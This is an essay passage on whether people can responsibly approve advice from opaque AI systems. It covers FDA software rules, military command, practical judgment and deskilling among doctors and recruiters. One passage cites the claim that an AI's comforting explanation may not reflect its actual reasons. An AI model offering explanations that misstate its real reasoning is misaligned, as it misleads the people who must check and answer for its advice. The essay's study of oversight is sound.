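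American law lets the neurologist's hospital choose between medical software that explains its recommendations and software backed by evidence. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but kept the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis. To meet that requirement, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data, the method and how well the developer has tested it.

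The neurologist's adviser would fail this test, because "switch him to the second drug" gives her no basis to review. Hospitals could still use it, but it would count as a device, and the FDA could require its developer to show that it was safe and effective. Programs that read electrocardiograms are devices whether or not they give reasons, because they analyse a medical signal. Requiring evidence of safety and effectiveness is close to Alex John London's view that good trials can stand in for an explanation. It protects patients from unreliable software, but the neurologist still has nothing more to tell the man when he asks why he should change his medicine.

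### Military command

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the dispute over human approval is especially sharp in that field. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions even when commanders can't understand its advice. Its historical example is General Grant's plan in 1863 to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. General Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and the city fell.

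Hill and Blair expect AI systems to propose plans that look reckless to commanders. They think that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand, and that a comforting explanation of it may not reflect the system's actual reasons. They also cite a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic. Such a delay could let an enemy with fewer scruples act first.

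One proposal is to have several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, in place of explanations. Artillery crews already fire only when separate calculations agree closely enough. If the AI systems agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate.

The value of this check depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose a commander has two possible plans, and each of two systems picks the worse one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only about 1.2 percent of the cases where they agree. But if half of each system's errors come from a fault the systems share, such as the same misleading intelligence, the figure rises to nearly 6 percent. The check also works against original plans. If only the best system had seen the point of Grant's march, the others would have disagreed,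 and the decision would have gone back to people like Sherman.

The comparison with Grant also leaves out that Grant was answerable for his plan. Sherman could ask him for his reasons, and Grant would have had to answer for the dead if the plan had failed. A commander who approves an opaque plan can say that two systems agreed on it, but unless she has judged these matters herself, she can't say why soldiers had to die where they did or why she thought the expected harm to civilians was justified.

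### Whether practical judgment can make up for opacity

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person with good judgment can use an opaque system responsibly. They compare her to an animal handler, who learns from small signs what an animal is likely to do without knowing how its brain works. The user may also notice things that no list of rules would contain. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, which could make a person hesitate to kill him.

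They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should consider it if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all her important decisions, and if neither her staff nor a more predictable system can take over some of the work. For instance, she might let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles so she can concentrate on decisions about people. If she doesn't know enough about a system to set sensible limits on it, she shouldn't use it. Superiors should take the choice away from officers who lack the character to make it well.

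This lets her explain why she used the system, what she allowed it to do and what she kept for herself, even if she can't explain a particular output. But she has to estimate how much judgment she has left when she is already tired, and tired people may be bad at this. An animal handler also gets to know an animal by watching it repeatedly, whereas a commander may see few wars and a neurologist may wait months for each result. The American judges who did worse than a risk algorithm when they overrode it presumably trusted their judgment too.

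The rule also suits some decisions better than others. Wood and Rebera allow an opaque system if it clearly improves outcomes, but recommend it only when judgment would otherwise run out. If a system is right more often than a well-rested neurologist, she would harm patients by using it only on days when she was exhausted.

### Signing off without losing the skill

People whose job is to approve an adviser's verdicts may become less able to judge them. In an experiment that Buijsman describes, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, and they spent less time and effort on the task. This shows that their attention fell, but it might recover if they had a reason to concentrate.

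A loss of skill would be more serious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced an AI detection system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The result is still a warning for any hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes.

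Wood and Rebera reply that people who follow their rule will keep their skills because they will rarely use opaque systems. They admit they have no sure remedy when a system always takes over the same task. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, makes a similar case for continuing to train mathematicians, arguing that every complex system eventually fails in a way its designers didn't foresee, and that it takes many years to replace the people who could have found the fault.

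One way to keep people in practice is to have them decide some cases without AI. Buijsman describes a health insurer where an AI system pays straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Every refusal then comes from a person who can explain it. At the bank, an officer who had to find his own grounds for refusal would probably have written "unpaid debt", and the applicant would have replied that the debt wasn't hers.

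This can be expensive if people are much less accurate than the adviser. Suppose officers reassess the 1,000 applicants whom the adviser would refuse, 50 of them wrongly, and decide correctly 80 percent of the time. They will wrongly refuse only ten of the 50 but will lend to 190 applicants who won't repay. The bank would probably do better to keep the adviser's verdicts, tell applicants which entries counted against them and let officers hear appeals.

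The neurologist could instead write down her own opinion about each patient before she sees the adviser's. This keeps her in practice and takes only time, but it may make her stick to her first answer. In another study that Buijsman describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time, and they were no more accurate than people without the system. The hospital could therefore agree with her in advance that she will follow the adviser unless one of Lange's four exceptions applies. She would then have a reason to give the patient whenever she overruled it, and the hospital could check her first opinions to see whether she was losing her skill.
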